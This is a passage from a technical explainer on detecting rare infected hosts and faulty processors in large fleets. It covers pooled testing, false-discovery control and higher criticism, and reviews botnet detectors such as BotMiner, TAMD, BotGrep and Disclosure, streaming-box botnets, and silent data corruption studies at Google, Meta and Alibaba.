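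Failed connections also have innocent causes, such as a server that has moved or shut down. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection* (2011) found that Jung and colleagues' method gave more false positives on networks where services came and went more often. A modified version that tracked which services were available removed 29% of the false positives in one dataset and 77% in another.

An infected host can keep spreading the infection until a sequential test has enough evidence to flag it. In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) therefore combined a sequential test with a limit on how fast hosts can make connections.

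### How long to wait before acting

Wald's method minimises the number of observations, but the operator also has to consider the damage an infected host does while those observations are collected. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, studied how long to wait after an intrusion signal before acting on it. Their problem concerned users, very few of whom are hackers.

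They calculated the best waiting time with dynamic programming, which accounts for future decisions. Because the result is hard to apply in many situations, they also derived a "myopic" policy that is easier to use. In simulations, it behaved much like the optimal policy and did better than common rules such as "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals.

Waiting for a second alarm before disconnecting a host can reduce the expected loss. Suppose the example detector tests each host once a day, with independent errors. Let c be the loss from disconnecting a healthy host and L the damage an infected host does in a day. After one alarm, the host has a 1.9% chance of being infected, so disconnecting it immediately has an expected loss of 0.98c. Waiting for a second alarm reduces that to about 0.01c but adds 0.019L in expected damage. Ignoring the few infected hosts that the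 second test misses, waiting has the lower expected loss if L is less than about 52c.

After two alarms the chance of infection is 64%, and waiting for a third is worthwhile only if L is less than about 0.55c. An operator who thinks a day of infection does ten times as much harm as a needless disconnection should therefore wait after the first alarm and act on the second. If a day of infection does 100 times as much harm, the operator should act on the first.

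Sometimes it is better not to respond to every sign of an intrusion, even when the detector is perfect. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) models a system with three states and three possible responses. Occasional resets can be better in the long run than responding at the intermediate stages of an attack, depending on how attacks develop and how well the responses work. The model also allows resets before any intrusion begins.

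### Testing hosts in pools

When infected hosts are rare, most groups of hosts contain none, so a single test could clear a whole group. Dorfman (1943) proposed pooled testing in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, when US authorities were screening military recruits for syphilis. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2021) describe how the laboratory splits each blood sample in half and mixes halves from, say, five people. If the mixture tests negative, all five are clear. Otherwise, the laboratory tests each person's remaining half separately.

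With pools of k hosts and a perfect test, the number of tests per host is

1/k + 1 − (1 − π)<sup>k</sup>

The first term is each host's share of the pool test. The rest is the chance that its pool contains an infected host, in which case every host in the pool needs another test. For a small base rate π, the total is close to 1/k + kπ, which is lowest when k is about 1/√π.

At a base rate of 1 in 5,000, the best pool size is about 71. The example fleet then has about 1,400 pools, of which about 20 are positive, and retesting the hosts in those pools takes another 1,400 tests. The total is about 2,800 tests instead of 100,000. If all 20 infected hosts were in one pool, the total would be about 1,500, so it helps to pool hosts that are likely to share an infection, such as cameras of the same model. The saving shrinks as the base rate rises. At 1 in 1,000, pooling needs about 6% as many tests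 as individual testing, and at base rates above about 31% it saves nothing.

UCD's *Group Testing with Error Correction* points out that real tests are imperfect, while much of the classical theory assumes they are perfectly reliable. Errors are manageable if they are independent and pooling doesn't weaken the signal. With the example detector's error rates at both stages, the search would take about 3,700 tests and find 18 infected hosts, with 23 false alarms. Individual testing would produce far more false alarms, because in the two-stage search a healthy host has to be in a flagged pool and then set off the detector itself.

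Pooling weakens many signals, however. Suppose an infected host sends traffic five standard deviations above the normal level for a single host. In the total traffic of 71 hosts, random variation is √71, or about 8.4, times as large, so the same increase is only 0.6 standard deviations. A pooled test of total traffic would miss it. Searching the 71 hosts' combined connection records for the address of a known botnet server would still work, because one match stands out. Pooling therefore works better for signature matching than for anomaly detection.

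### Limiting the share of false finds

If a test gives each host a score, the operator has to choose a threshold for flagging hosts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the scores to set a threshold that limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged hosts that are false alarms.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a p-value for each host, which is the chance that a healthy host would score at least as high. The operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with qk/N, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate and N is the number of hosts. The operator then finds the largest k whose p-value is no higher than this limit and flags the first k hosts.

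If the threshold is qk/N, about N × qk/N = qk healthy hosts will have p-values below it by chance, which is a share q of the k hosts flagged. In the example fleet, with q set to 10%, the limit is 1 in a million for the smallest p-value and 1 in 50,000 for the twentieth. If 20 hosts are flagged, about two should be false positives.

The threshold rises with the number of suspicious hosts. In an outbreak with 2,000 finds, it would rise to 1 in 500. This is an advantage over a fixed review quota, although reviewers still need time to check the extra hosts. The 10% is an average over many searches, and a particular search may do much worse. In a clean fleet every find is false, so the procedure keeps to the 10% average by flagging no hosts in about 90% of searches.

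Getting accurate p-values is the difficult part, because the example fleet has too few hosts to confirm a rate as low as 1 in 50,000. Operators often extrapolate from a normal distribution instead, which fails if some healthy hosts are very unusual. If 1% of healthy hosts have p-values that are wrongly below 1 in 50,000, the procedure will flag about 1,000 of them while appearing to keep false finds to 10%.

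### Knowing that some hosts are bad, but not which

The scores from a whole fleet can show that some hosts are infected even when no single host looks suspicious enough to investigate. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the idea with a story about a young researcher who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested testing whether the number of significant results was itself significant, and called this "higher criticism".

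Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea from the 5% level to a whole range of levels. If p<sub>(i)</sub> is the i-th smallest of N p-values, their statistic is the largest value of

√N × (i/N − p<sub>(i)</sub>) / √(p<sub>(i)</sub>(1 − p<sub>(i)</sub>))

usually over the smaller half of the p-values. At each level, this is the number of hosts beyond that level minus the number expected in a clean fleet, measured in standard deviations. Taking the maximum lets the operator search without knowing in advance how many hosts are infected or how strongly the infection affects their scores.

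The maximum can be fairly high even in a clean fleet because it is taken over many levels. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations of 125,000 tests with nothing to find, in which one version of the maximum exceeded 3.3 only 5% of the time. This version ignores p-values below 1/N, which otherwise make the maximum very high by chance.

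They also simulated a million scores, of which 1,000 were shifted upwards by two standard deviations. The statistic clearly separated these cases from ones with no shifted scores. If the scores belonged to hosts, about 300 would be more than 3.5 standard deviations above average, compared with about 233 in a clean fleet. That excess is 4.4 times the standard deviation of the count in a clean fleet, so the operator could be confident that some hosts were infected. But only about 67 of the 300 would be infected, and the other 933 or so infected hosts would have lower scores.

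### How strong the signal has to be

Theory gives the signal strength needed for each of these tasks when healthy scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and infection raises a host's average score by a fixed shift. The parameter β sets the share of infected hosts, N<sup>−β</sup>, and r sets the size of the shift, √(2r log N), where log is the natural logarithm. For the example fleet, β is about 0.74.

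Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper gives the boundary for detecting that a fleet contains any infected hosts. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, r must exceed β − 1/2. For β between 3/4 and 1, r must exceed (1 − √(1 − β))<sup>2</sup>. Above this boundary, higher criticism becomes almost certain to succeed as the fleet grows, and below it every method fails.

Identifying the infected hosts is harder. Gao and Stoev (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, give two boundaries for r. When r is greater than β, the share of flagged hosts that are uninfected and the share of infected hosts missed can both shrink to zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure achieves this with suitable settings. Finding every infected host with no false alarms requires r to be greater than (1 + √(1 − β))<sup>2</sup>.

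Taking several independent readings from each host and averaging them makes the shift easier to see, because m readings multiply it by √m relative to the noise. For the example fleet, the boundaries are:

| Goal | Shift needed, in standard deviations | Readings needed, compared with detection |
|---|---|---|
| Know that the fleet contains infected hosts | 2.4 | 1 |
| Identify nearly all of them, with few false finds | 4.1 | 3.1 times as many |
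| Identify all of them, with no false finds | 7.2 | 9.5 times as many |

An operator who has only just detected that there are infections therefore needs about three times as many readings to find most of them.

These boundaries apply in the limit of infinitely large fleets, and 100,000 hosts are too few for them to be accurate. At a shift of 2.4, about three healthy hosts and one infected host would score above 4, which is hardly different from a clean fleet. An even chance of detection would require a shift of a little over 3. Higher criticism would then have no real advantage over checking the single highest score, because with only 20 infected hosts β is almost 3/4, where Donoho and Jin show that the two methods become equally good in theory. Higher criticism is more useful when infections are more numerous and individually weaker.

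The boundary for identification is optimistic too. At a shift of 4.1, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% false discovery rate would find only about nine of the 20 infected hosts. It would need a shift of about 5.5 to find 18.

### Which assumptions fail in real fleets

Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived a detection boundary for many distributions besides the normal and showed that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. But the method requires the operator to know how healthy hosts' scores are distributed, as *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out.

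A small mistake about that distribution can produce a convincing false alarm. Suppose the true standard deviation of healthy scores in the example fleet is 5% larger than the operator thinks. About 2,840 healthy hosts will then score above 2, instead of the expected 2,275. The higher-criticism statistic will be at least 12, far above the limit of 3.3, even if no host is infected.

Donoho and Jin had a similar problem with measurements of gene activity, where the scores did not match the theoretical distribution. They rescaled the scores using the mean and standard deviation of the scores themselves. An operator can do the same, but rescaling doesn't help if a few healthy hosts have extreme scores. Comparing the fleet's current scores with those from an earlier period would account for oddities that were already present then, but not for new ones.

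Hosts in a fleet are also rarely independent. An update that slightly raises the scores of 1,000 hosts produces the same pattern as 1,000 weak infections. Correlation is less of a problem for exact identification. Gao and Stoev prove that a strict threshold can identify every infected host above their third boundary, however the hosts' errors are related. Infections shift scores by different amounts, so an operator may find the obvious ones and miss the rest.

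In *When Gossip is Good* (2006), Dash, Kveton and colleagues tested a practical system for detecting that a network was infected without first identifying the infected hosts. They used five weeks of traffic from 37 computers at Intel and added simulated traffic from a slow worm, a program that copies itself between computers. Each computer had a weak detector that raised an alarm if the computer made more than about four new connections in 50 seconds. That rate was well within the normal range, so one detector acting alone would have raised thousands of false alarms over the five weeks.

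The computers shared their results, and each used them to estimate whether the whole network was under attack. The best method modelled how the number of infected computers would grow during an outbreak. At one false alarm a week, it detected the worm when about 4% of the computers, or one or two machines, were infected. A standard method for detecting changes in an average did so only after more than 20% were infected. Simply counting alarms detected the worm only after every computer was infected, even at 100 false alarms a week.

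Dash and colleagues also simulated a network of 500 computers by reusing the traffic from the original 37, and one of their methods did even better there. But those computers were not really independent, and the worm found its targets by guessing addresses. They expected that a worm could probably defeat the system if it had a complete list of the network's addresses and its copies divided the targets among themselves.

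## Finding infected hosts on a network

The alarms at Intel could show that a worm was somewhere on the network, but an operator also needs to know which hosts to disconnect. Researchers have mostly tried to find infected hosts from their traffic, because an operator can record traffic at the edge of the network without installing anything on the hosts.

### Signs of infection and their innocent causes

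Most malware has to contact a controller for instructions, often at regular intervals. Yen (2011), in *Detecting Stealthy Malware Using Behavioral Features in Network Traffic*, recorded two bots (infected hosts under remote control) that sent their controller a message every 90 seconds while they waited for commands. Oprea, Li and colleagues, in *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data*, found fairly regular timing in 39 of 43 backdoor programs from one hacking group.

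But mail programs, chat programs and update checkers also make regular connections. Oprea and colleagues searched records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included simulated attacks. On the days they used for testing, they found 16,803 cases of a host contacting a domain at regular intervals. Only 18 of these, about 1 in 930, belonged to the attacks.

Hosts with the same malware also tend to contact the same little-known addresses, but so do computers whose users opened the same link or have the same browser toolbar.

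Many bots also scan for new victims, send spam or download more malware. *BotMiner*, by Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, cites a study of thousands of botnets in which about 53% of commands related to scanning. But a file-sharing program can look like a scanner because it makes many failed connections when other users have gone offline, and anyone who installs software downloads a program, as a bot might. On a university network with fewer than 900 active hosts, which Gu and colleagues believed was clean, their monitor logged between 1,671 and 8,270 suspicious activities a day.

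Some bots have no central controller and pass commands among themselves, which makes their traffic look like file sharing. Yen used three tests to tell infected hosts from file-sharing hosts, which transfer more data, change partners more often, and have less machine-like timing. The tests detected up to 87.5% of hosts infected with a program called Storm, at a false-positive rate of 0.47%.

### Evidence from several hosts

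When infections are rare, none of these signs is enough on its own to identify an infected host, but the same harmless unusual behaviour seldom occurs on several hosts at once. Suppose 1% of the healthy hosts in the example fleet start regular contact with a little-known address on a given day. A detector for this behaviour will flag about 1,000 healthy hosts and, at best, all 20 infected ones, so at most about 2% of its alarms will be real.

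Now suppose the detector flags a host only if another host contacts the same address. If each of the 1,000 healthy hosts contacts one of 100,000 little-known addresses at random, only about ten will share an address with another. If the 20 infected hosts all contact the same controller, the detector will still flag all of them, and about two thirds of its alarms will be real.

This rule misses a lone infection. If the 20 hosts had 20 different controllers, the detector would find none of them. It would also find very few if the fleet were split into 1,000 offices of 100 hosts and each office examined only its own traffic, because infected hosts would rarely be in the same office.

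A shared address can suggest infection, but in peer comparison it is a reason for less suspicion. A detector therefore needs other evidence to determine whether hosts that share an address are infected.

### Matching communication with malicious activity

BotMiner looks for hosts that communicate in similar ways and also carry out similar malicious activities. It analyses a day of traffic between a network and the outside world in three steps:

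1. It combines each host's connections to the same outside address and port into one record, leaving out popular websites and connections that were never completed. It describes each record with 52 numbers, which show how connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second varied. A clustering algorithm then groups similar records.
2. It logs hosts that scan, send spam, download programs or attack other machines. It groups hosts that did the same thing, such as scanning the same ports, and discards groups with only one host.
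3. It gives each host a score based on how much its groups overlap. For a communication group C and an activity group A, the overlap is |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|, the number of hosts in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

Groups of hosts doing different kinds of activity can also overlap, so a host that both scans and sends spam can get a high score even if its communication looks normal. In the tests, any host with a score above zero was a suspect.

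Gu and colleagues ran BotMiner for ten days in late 2007 on the network of Georgia Tech's College of Computing, which had between 638 and 878 active hosts a day. They treated the traffic as clean after checking it with two other botnet detectors. BotMiner flagged between zero and nine hosts a day, many of which had downloaded programs from websites that weren't on its list of popular sites.

To measure the detection rate, the researchers added recordings of eight botnets, one at a time, to the second day's traffic. BotMiner detected all eight and found 372 of their 374 bots.

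This test was probably easier than a real search. The recording of the largest botnet, with 259 bots, contained only control traffic, so the researchers assumed that BotMiner would have detected the scanning. These bots also made up about 41% of the day's hosts. The five smallest botnets, with four bots each, are more realistic, and BotMiner missed only one of those 20 bots. But the researchers generated all five recordings themselves.

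A botnet operator can evade detection by BotMiner by giving every bot a different task, or by having bots wait several days between receiving a command and acting on it. Gu and colleagues do not count bots that receive individual commands as a botnet, and recommend finding them with a detector that instead tracks the history of a single host.

### A million hosts

Over the ten days, BotMiner raised 37 false alarms in 7,909 host-days, a false-positive rate of 0.47% per host per day. On a network of a million hosts, that rate would produce about 4,700 false alarms a day. If 1 in 5,000 hosts were infected, as in the example fleet, and BotMiner found all 200, about 4% of its alarms would be real.

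The alarms come in groups, which reduces the work. The 37 false alarms formed 14 groups, so a million hosts would produce about 1,800 such groups a day. At half an hour per group, analysts would spend about 900 hours a day on them.

These figures assume that the operator runs BotMiner separately on about 1,260 networks the size of the one at Georgia Tech. Running it on all million hosts together would probably produce more false alarms per host, because BotMiner discards activities that only one host carried out, and an activity unique among 800 hosts is unlikely to be unique among a million. Running it separately avoids this but misses a botnet with only one bot in each network.

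### New destinations shared by several hosts

Yen's system, TAMD, can find bots that are only waiting for commands, because it doesn't rely on detecting malicious activity. It uses connection summaries that include the first 64 bytes of each message.

TAMD first lists outside subnets (blocks of 256 addresses) that no host on the network contacted during comparable earlier periods, such as the same hour in previous weeks. It groups hosts by which of these subnets they contact. It then compares messages that different hosts in a group sent to the same subnet, and keeps the group if more than 30% of the pairs are similar. Two messages count as similar if at most 15 edits, such as changing a character or moving a block of text, can turn one into the other. Finally, it keeps only groups in which more than 90% of the hosts appear to run the same operating system, since most malware infects only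 one.

Yen tested TAMD on traffic from Carnegie Mellon University, whose network had over 33,000 active addresses in its busiest hour. The data covered 9 am to 3 pm for three weeks in late 2007. Yen added real malware traffic to the traffic of randomly chosen campus hosts, usually three to eight at a time.

The first step left an average of between 35 and 54 groups an hour, depending on the malware. Comparing messages reduced the number to about three or four, and checking operating systems reduced it to two or three, including the infected group. TAMD found every infected host in all but one experiment, in which it found 87.5% of a botnet's 340 bots.

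TAMD produced an average of 1.23 false groups an hour, often with fewer than five hosts. This is a small number for such a large network, but the test had an infected group in every hour. If an infected group appeared in only one hour a week and TAMD ran for six hours every day, there would be about 52 false groups for each real one.

Yen also excluded two kinds of healthy machine from the analysis because they had caused errors. In early tests, TAMD often missed the infected hosts and reported machines belonging to PlanetLab, a platform for network experiments. The PlanetLab machines behaved so differently from everything else that they distorted the grouping. A machine that relayed traffic for the anonymity network Tor sometimes ended up in the same group as infected hosts. An operator could also exclude such machines, but would first have to identify them.

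Yen also chose TAMD's thresholds from the evaluation, so the results may somewhat overstate its performance. Encryption defeats the comparison of messages, the step that removed most of the false groups. Yen suggests treating all encrypted messages as similar, but this would let many more innocent groups through on a network where most traffic is encrypted.

### Bots that contact each other

*BotGrep*, by Nagaraja, Mittal and colleagues, uses only the record of which hosts contacted which, so it doesn't need to read encrypted traffic. It treats this record as a graph, with a node for each host and a link between any two that communicated.

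Their method finds botnets without a central controller, whose bots keep links to other bots throughout the botnet. Imagine starting at one node and repeatedly moving along a random link. Inside such a botnet, this random walk can soon end up almost anywhere. In the rest of the graph, it takes longer to spread out. BotGrep uses this difference in three steps:

1. It calculates where short random walks from all the nodes would probably end, adjusts for the number of links each node has, and groups nodes with similar results.
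2. Within a group, it runs more random walks and estimates each node's probability of belonging to a part of the graph where walks spread quickly. It keeps nodes with a probability above 50%.
3. It repeats the second step until the remaining nodes pass several tests. For example, they must have similar numbers of links, and there must be no small set of links whose removal would split them into two parts.

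In one example, the researchers placed a botnet of 10,000 nodes in a graph of 104,426. The first step produced a group of 17,576 nodes. Three rounds of the second step reduced the group to 10,143, of which 9,905 were bots and 238 were not.

Nagaraja and colleagues tested BotGrep on synthetic botnets added to real traffic from the American research network Abilene and other internet links. They report that it finds 93–99% of bots with a false-positive rate below 0.6%, even with only part of the graph. Their tables include one lower result, 91%, for a botnet of 100 bots in a partial view.

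The number of false alarms from BotGrep depends mainly on the size of the botnet, so it would be wrong to apply one false-positive rate to every fleet. When the researchers increased the background from 3.8 million nodes to 30 million and kept 100,000 bots of the same design, the rate fell from 0.09% to 0.01%, about 3,000 false alarms in both cases. The highest rate, 0.58%, came from a botnet of 10,000 in the Abilene graph. That rate would normally be far too high for finding a few machines in a large fleet, but about 95% of the nodes flagged in that test were bots.

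The bigger difficulty is that legitimate file-sharing networks can have the same structure as botnets. BotGrep therefore needs other evidence that some nodes are malicious, such as a few bots that researchers have caught in decoy computers. If it flagged a file-sharing network as a botnet, nearly all its alarms would be false. Each node in the Abilene data was a block of 256 addresses, so an operator would still have to find the infected host within the block.

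BotGrep works best when several internet providers combine their records, which they may be reluctant to share, so the researchers designed a way to run the random walks on encrypted data. They estimate that in a search covering 30 million hosts, the provider doing the most work would need about 200 days of processor time, which it could divide among many machines.

### Finding the controller

Another approach is to look for controllers and then check which hosts contact them. Bilge, Balzarotti and colleagues did this in *DISCLOSURE* using flow records, which many routers already produce. A flow record gives the addresses, ports, times and amount of data for one direction of a connection, but not its content.

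The Disclosure system first separates servers from ordinary hosts. It then checks each server's traffic for three signs of a botnet controller. Messages between a controller and its bots tend to be short and similar in size. Bots connect at similar intervals and keep trying if the controller disappears. They also connect at all hours, while most legitimate servers have fewer visitors at night. Disclosure learns from known examples how to combine measurements of these signs.

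The researchers tested Disclosure on a European university network and on a large internet provider that recorded only one flow in 10,000. They used known controllers and popular websites as examples. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Disclosure found 64% of the known controllers on the university network and 67% on the provider's.

They then ran Disclosure on the other servers. With 53,426 servers on the university network, a false-positive rate of 1% should give at most 534 false alarms. Disclosure flagged 12,383 servers there, or 23%, and 10% of those on the provider's network. It is more plausible that the false-positive rate was far above 1% than that so many servers were controllers. The popular websites were probably unrepresentative, since most servers have fewer and less varied visitors. Some of the healthy servers that Disclosure flagged in the first test had apparently broken down,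 and their clients kept sending the same data without getting an answer.

Bilge and colleagues therefore added reputation scores. Three public services supplied information about malicious activity in each server's network, and Disclosure dropped alarms about servers in networks with a good record. This reduced the university's 12,383 alarms to 1,779, which was still too many to check by hand. With the strictest setting, which had caught about a third of known controllers with no false alarms in the first test, the two networks together produced 111 alarms in a week.

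The paper's introduction counts all 111 as true positives, but a web search linked only 36 of them to malware. About ten appeared to be legitimate, and many of the rest were no longer reachable three weeks later. Precision was therefore between 32% and about 90%.

The reputation filter also gives attackers a reason to put their controllers in networks with good reputations. Bilge and colleagues argue that this would at least make the attackers' work harder.

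A large provider can use this method to find a host that is the only infected one in its home or office. The host's controller may have other bots elsewhere, and once the provider has identified the controller, a single connection to it is strong evidence of infection. However, Disclosure couldn't find controllers with very few bots because it ignored servers that received fewer than 20 or 50 recorded flows.

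### From simulated attacks to a company's logs

Oprea and colleagues tested one approach on simulated and real infections. Their system considers only domains that nobody in the organisation had visited before and that few hosts contact that day, with a threshold of ten. This filter removes popular new websites, but also the controller of a large outbreak.

The system looks among these domains for likely controllers, using evidence such as regular contact, a recent registration date, and visits from hosts with unusual software. It then examines the other rare domains visited by the hosts that contacted those controllers. It adds the most suspicious domain to its list, along with any other hosts that visited it, and repeats until no remaining domain scores above a threshold. The researchers call this belief propagation. The security team can also start it from domains or hosts they already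 know to be bad.

One method uses evidence from several destinations as well as several hosts. A newly infected host often visits a few of the attacker's domains in quick succession. Across half of the simulated attacks, 56% of the intervals between a host's first visits to two malicious domains were under 160 seconds, compared with 3.8% when one domain was malicious and the other legitimate. Such a short interval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 15.

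The Los Alamos data contained 20 simulated attacks, and for 19 of them the organisers revealed at least one infected host as a hint. The second test used two months of web logs from a company with over 100,000 hosts, the first month for training and the second for the search:

| | Simulated attacks at Los Alamos | Real company |
|---|---|---|
| Domains reported | 60 | 375 |
| Malicious or suspicious | 59 (98%) | 289 (77%) |
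| Legitimate | 1 | 86 |
| Malicious domains missed | 4 of 63 | Unknown |

The percentages in the second row are precision, though the paper calls them "true detection rates". Precision was lower in the company, at 77%, and even that may be too high. Of the 289 domains counted as correct detections, virus scanners or the company's own lists had already identified 191. An analyst classified the other 98 as malicious or suspicious, and "suspicious" included domains that no longer worked or had no real website. Counting only the 191 as correct gives a precision of 51%.

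Without any hints, the system reported 265 of the 7.3 million domains that the company's hosts had visited. Of those reported, 63 were legitimate, so 24% of the alarms were false even though the false-positive rate was only about 1 in 116,000. The legitimate domains included advertising networks, games and file-sharing services that hosts contacted at regular intervals or that had been registered recently. All five domains the system reported in the simulation without a hint were malicious, but that simulation covered only one attack.

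The detection rate probably fell too. In a separate test on the company's data, the part of the system that looks for controllers caught only 55% of the known malicious domains, while flagging about 10% of the others. The overlap between the two ways of running the system also suggests that it missed many. It found 108 malicious or suspicious domains when it started from known bad ones and 202 when it had no hints, but only 21 were in both sets. If the two searches were independent, there would be about 1,040 such domains (202 × 108 / 21), and the searches together would have found 28% of them. This is only a rough indication, because the searches probably weren't independent, and the estimate is too high if they tend to find different attacks.

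The company could set thresholds to match the number of alarms its analysts could handle, but keeping that number small meant missing most of the controllers. At the lowest threshold tested, the controller detector flagged 114 domains, of which 97 (85%) were malicious or suspicious. At the highest, it flagged only 19, of which 18 (95%) were malicious or suspicious.

### Streaming boxes infected before sale

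In 2026 an investigation of television streaming boxes began with unusual traffic on the home networks they were connected to. Plume (2026), which manages home networks for internet providers, says that after a customer alerted it, its operations centre noticed an unusually large number of streaming devices sending enough abnormal outbound traffic to make home networks unstable. Investigators then examined several models of a box called SuperBox and found that a streaming app was secretly relaying strangers' traffic through the owners' connections. Each device made tens of thousands of connections a day to thousands of destinations.

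Plume could see many similar cases at once because it monitors 40 million households. But the relay software stays dormant until someone activates it, so an infected box would presumably not have stood out before then.

XCPE, another botnet of streaming boxes, had more than 1.3 million members. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* attributes it to Videostrong, a manufacturer that built a backdoor into its products. Google's security tests missed the backdoor because the malicious code loaded only after a box first started up. IT-Online's *Set-top box botnet hit more than 41 000 SA homes* (2026) reports that the security company TrendAI identified 41,651 affected devices in South African homes.

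If every box of a model has the backdoor from the start, comparing a box with its own past behavior or with its peers will not reveal it. A search limited to streaming boxes would miss some infected devices. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) says the malware was also in karaoke machines and telehealth devices.

Google and its partners shut down XCPE's controllers, so the operators can no longer use the infected boxes, and nobody had to find each box to stop them. According to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026), Google estimates that this also cut off at least 10 million devices infected in other ways. But the boxes are still infected, and the malware reinstalls itself after a restart.

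Researchers can also find a botnet's members by taking over its controller domains. Mynavi News' *Android TVなど標的とする大規模なボットネット発見、8年間潜伏* (2024) describes how researchers studying Bigpanzi, an earlier streaming-box botnet, registered two of its controller domains that had expired and recorded which devices made contact. They saw up to 170,000 connections a day and, after removing duplicates, counted more than 100,000 devices. The botnet's operators noticed and attacked the researchers' servers, temporarily interrupting the monitoring.

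Healthy devices have almost no reason to contact such a domain, so this evidence should produce very few false alarms. It misses devices that are switched off or use other controllers. But if the researchers give an internet provider the addresses and connection times, the provider can identify an infected home even if no other customer has the same malware.

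## Finding processors and AI servers that compute wrongly

An operator can test a processor for silent data corruption by giving it a calculation and checking the answer. An infected streaming box has to contact a controller, which an internet provider can look for, but silent data corruption causes no such contact and leaves no error record.

### How a wrong power lost files

The Facebook processor that gave 0 for 1.1<sup>53</sup> was part of a system that stored files in compressed form. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size with a power function and checked that the size was above zero. When the bad core returned a size of 0, the software skipped the file and never wrote it to the database. Dixit and colleagues report that the application that needed those files then failed.

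The system split each job across many machines, so files went missing only when the bad core happened to handle them. Engineers logged every step on every machine to find the faulty host. The errors were still intermittent until the engineers ran the program on a single thread. Core 59 then failed every time, but only for certain numbers. For example, it gave 0 for 1.1<sup>68</sup>, which is about 652, but computed 1.1<sup>78</sup> correctly.

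Faults in the circuits that decode or schedule instructions usually crash the program, which makes them easier to notice. In *Veritas*, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) expect more silent errors from arithmetic circuits, especially those for floating-point numbers (which can have fractional parts) and vectors (several numbers processed at once). These circuits mostly handle data and have little influence on what the program does next, so the program carries on with a wrong number. They also tend to have little or no error checking, because checks would slow the processor down.

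### How common bad processors are

Google, Meta and Alibaba have all published rates of faulty processors. *Cores that don't count*, by Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, reports a few bad cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, by Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), reports about one faulty device in 1,000 at Meta. Earlier studies had assumed about one in a million because they considered only temporary errors from effects such as cosmic rays.

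The most precise figure comes from Alibaba. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested over a million processors during 32 months and found that 3.61 per 10,000 were faulty, or about 1 in 2,770. They tested at four stages:

| Stage | Faulty processors found, per million |
|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 78 |
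| After delivery to the data centre | 18 |
| After installing the system for production | 231 |
| During regular tests in production | 35 |
| Total | 361 |

About 90% of these processors never reached production. The rate varied from 8 per million for one chip design to 929 per million for another, so a fleet's average can be far from the rate for a particular design.

The three companies' rates don't necessarily conflict, because the companies used different tests on different chips and counted different units (cores per machine, devices and processors). The rates include only faults that someone found. Wang and colleagues know of faulty processors that their tests missed. Mitra and colleagues report that at least ten times as many defective chips get past factory tests as published industry targets allow.

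### When the right answer is known

An active test with a known answer has far fewer false positives than the network detectors in the previous section. Suppose a fleet has a million processors and 1,000 are bad. Suppose also that a test catches 30% of the bad ones and mistakenly fails one healthy processor in a million. The test produces 300 real alarms and one false alarm, a precision of 99.7%. A detector with the same detection rate and a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

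The operator's main problem is now the 700 bad processors that passed. Repeating the test can find more of them, and the operator can remove a processor after one failed test. If each test has an independent 30% chance of catching a bad processor, ten tests find 97% of them, with only about ten false alarms in the whole fleet.

Repeating the test works only if its misses are random. If 40% of the bad processors have faults that the test never triggers, repeating it will never find more than 60% of them. Persistent misses limit the detection rate, just as persistently odd machines limit precision in anomaly detection.

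Tests can still give false positives, for example when the memory is faulty rather than the processor. When Wang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of a failure, they sent the processor back to its manufacturer, and their figures include only processors that the manufacturer confirmed as faulty. A mistake in the test itself could be much worse, because every machine might fail at once. Engineers can usually recognise this, since so many processors are unlikely to develop the same fault on the same day.

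### What makes a fault appear

Dixit, Boyle and colleagues found that errors depended on the numbers in the calculation and on the processor's voltage, frequency, temperature and age. In one experiment, they ran the same sequence of calculations on a device every day. It gave correct results for six months and then failed.

A test can miss a fault if the processor isn't hot enough. One of Alibaba's processors failed a certain test only above 59°C. It idled at about 45°C, and several days of testing below 59°C produced no errors. A core in another processor failed only when the other cores were busy, because they warmed it up. Some errors became rarer after an update made the testing software more efficient, so that it produced less heat.

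Some faults showed up hundreds of times a minute under the right test, and others only once in 100 minutes. A one-minute test has about a 1% chance of triggering one of the rarer faults, but a job that ran the same calculations continuously would get about 14 wrong results a day.

In one Alibaba environment with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 tests detected no faults. Wang and colleagues suggest giving more time to tests that have found faults before. This is efficient for familiar faults, but some of the tests that lose time might be the only ones able to trigger a new kind. The researchers also suggest slowing down some work so that processors stay below the temperatures at which rarer faults appear.

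### Fleetscanner and Ripple

Meta uses two systems to run active tests across its fleet. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of production:

1. A machine becomes due for maintenance, such as a firmware upgrade or a repair, and Meta moves its work elsewhere.
2. Fleetscanner chooses tests that suit the type of machine and the time available.
3. It runs them, compares the answers with reference values, and records the conditions.
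4. A machine that fails goes into quarantine for investigation. The others return to work.

Ripple tests machines while they do their normal work. Engineers first adapt tests from Fleetscanner to run in short bursts. They measure how much the tests slow each kind of work and limit how many cores Ripple can use at once. Ripple then runs all the time, switching rapidly between tests and normal work.

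Dixit, Boyle and colleagues compared the two on one family of processor defects, using about three years of data:

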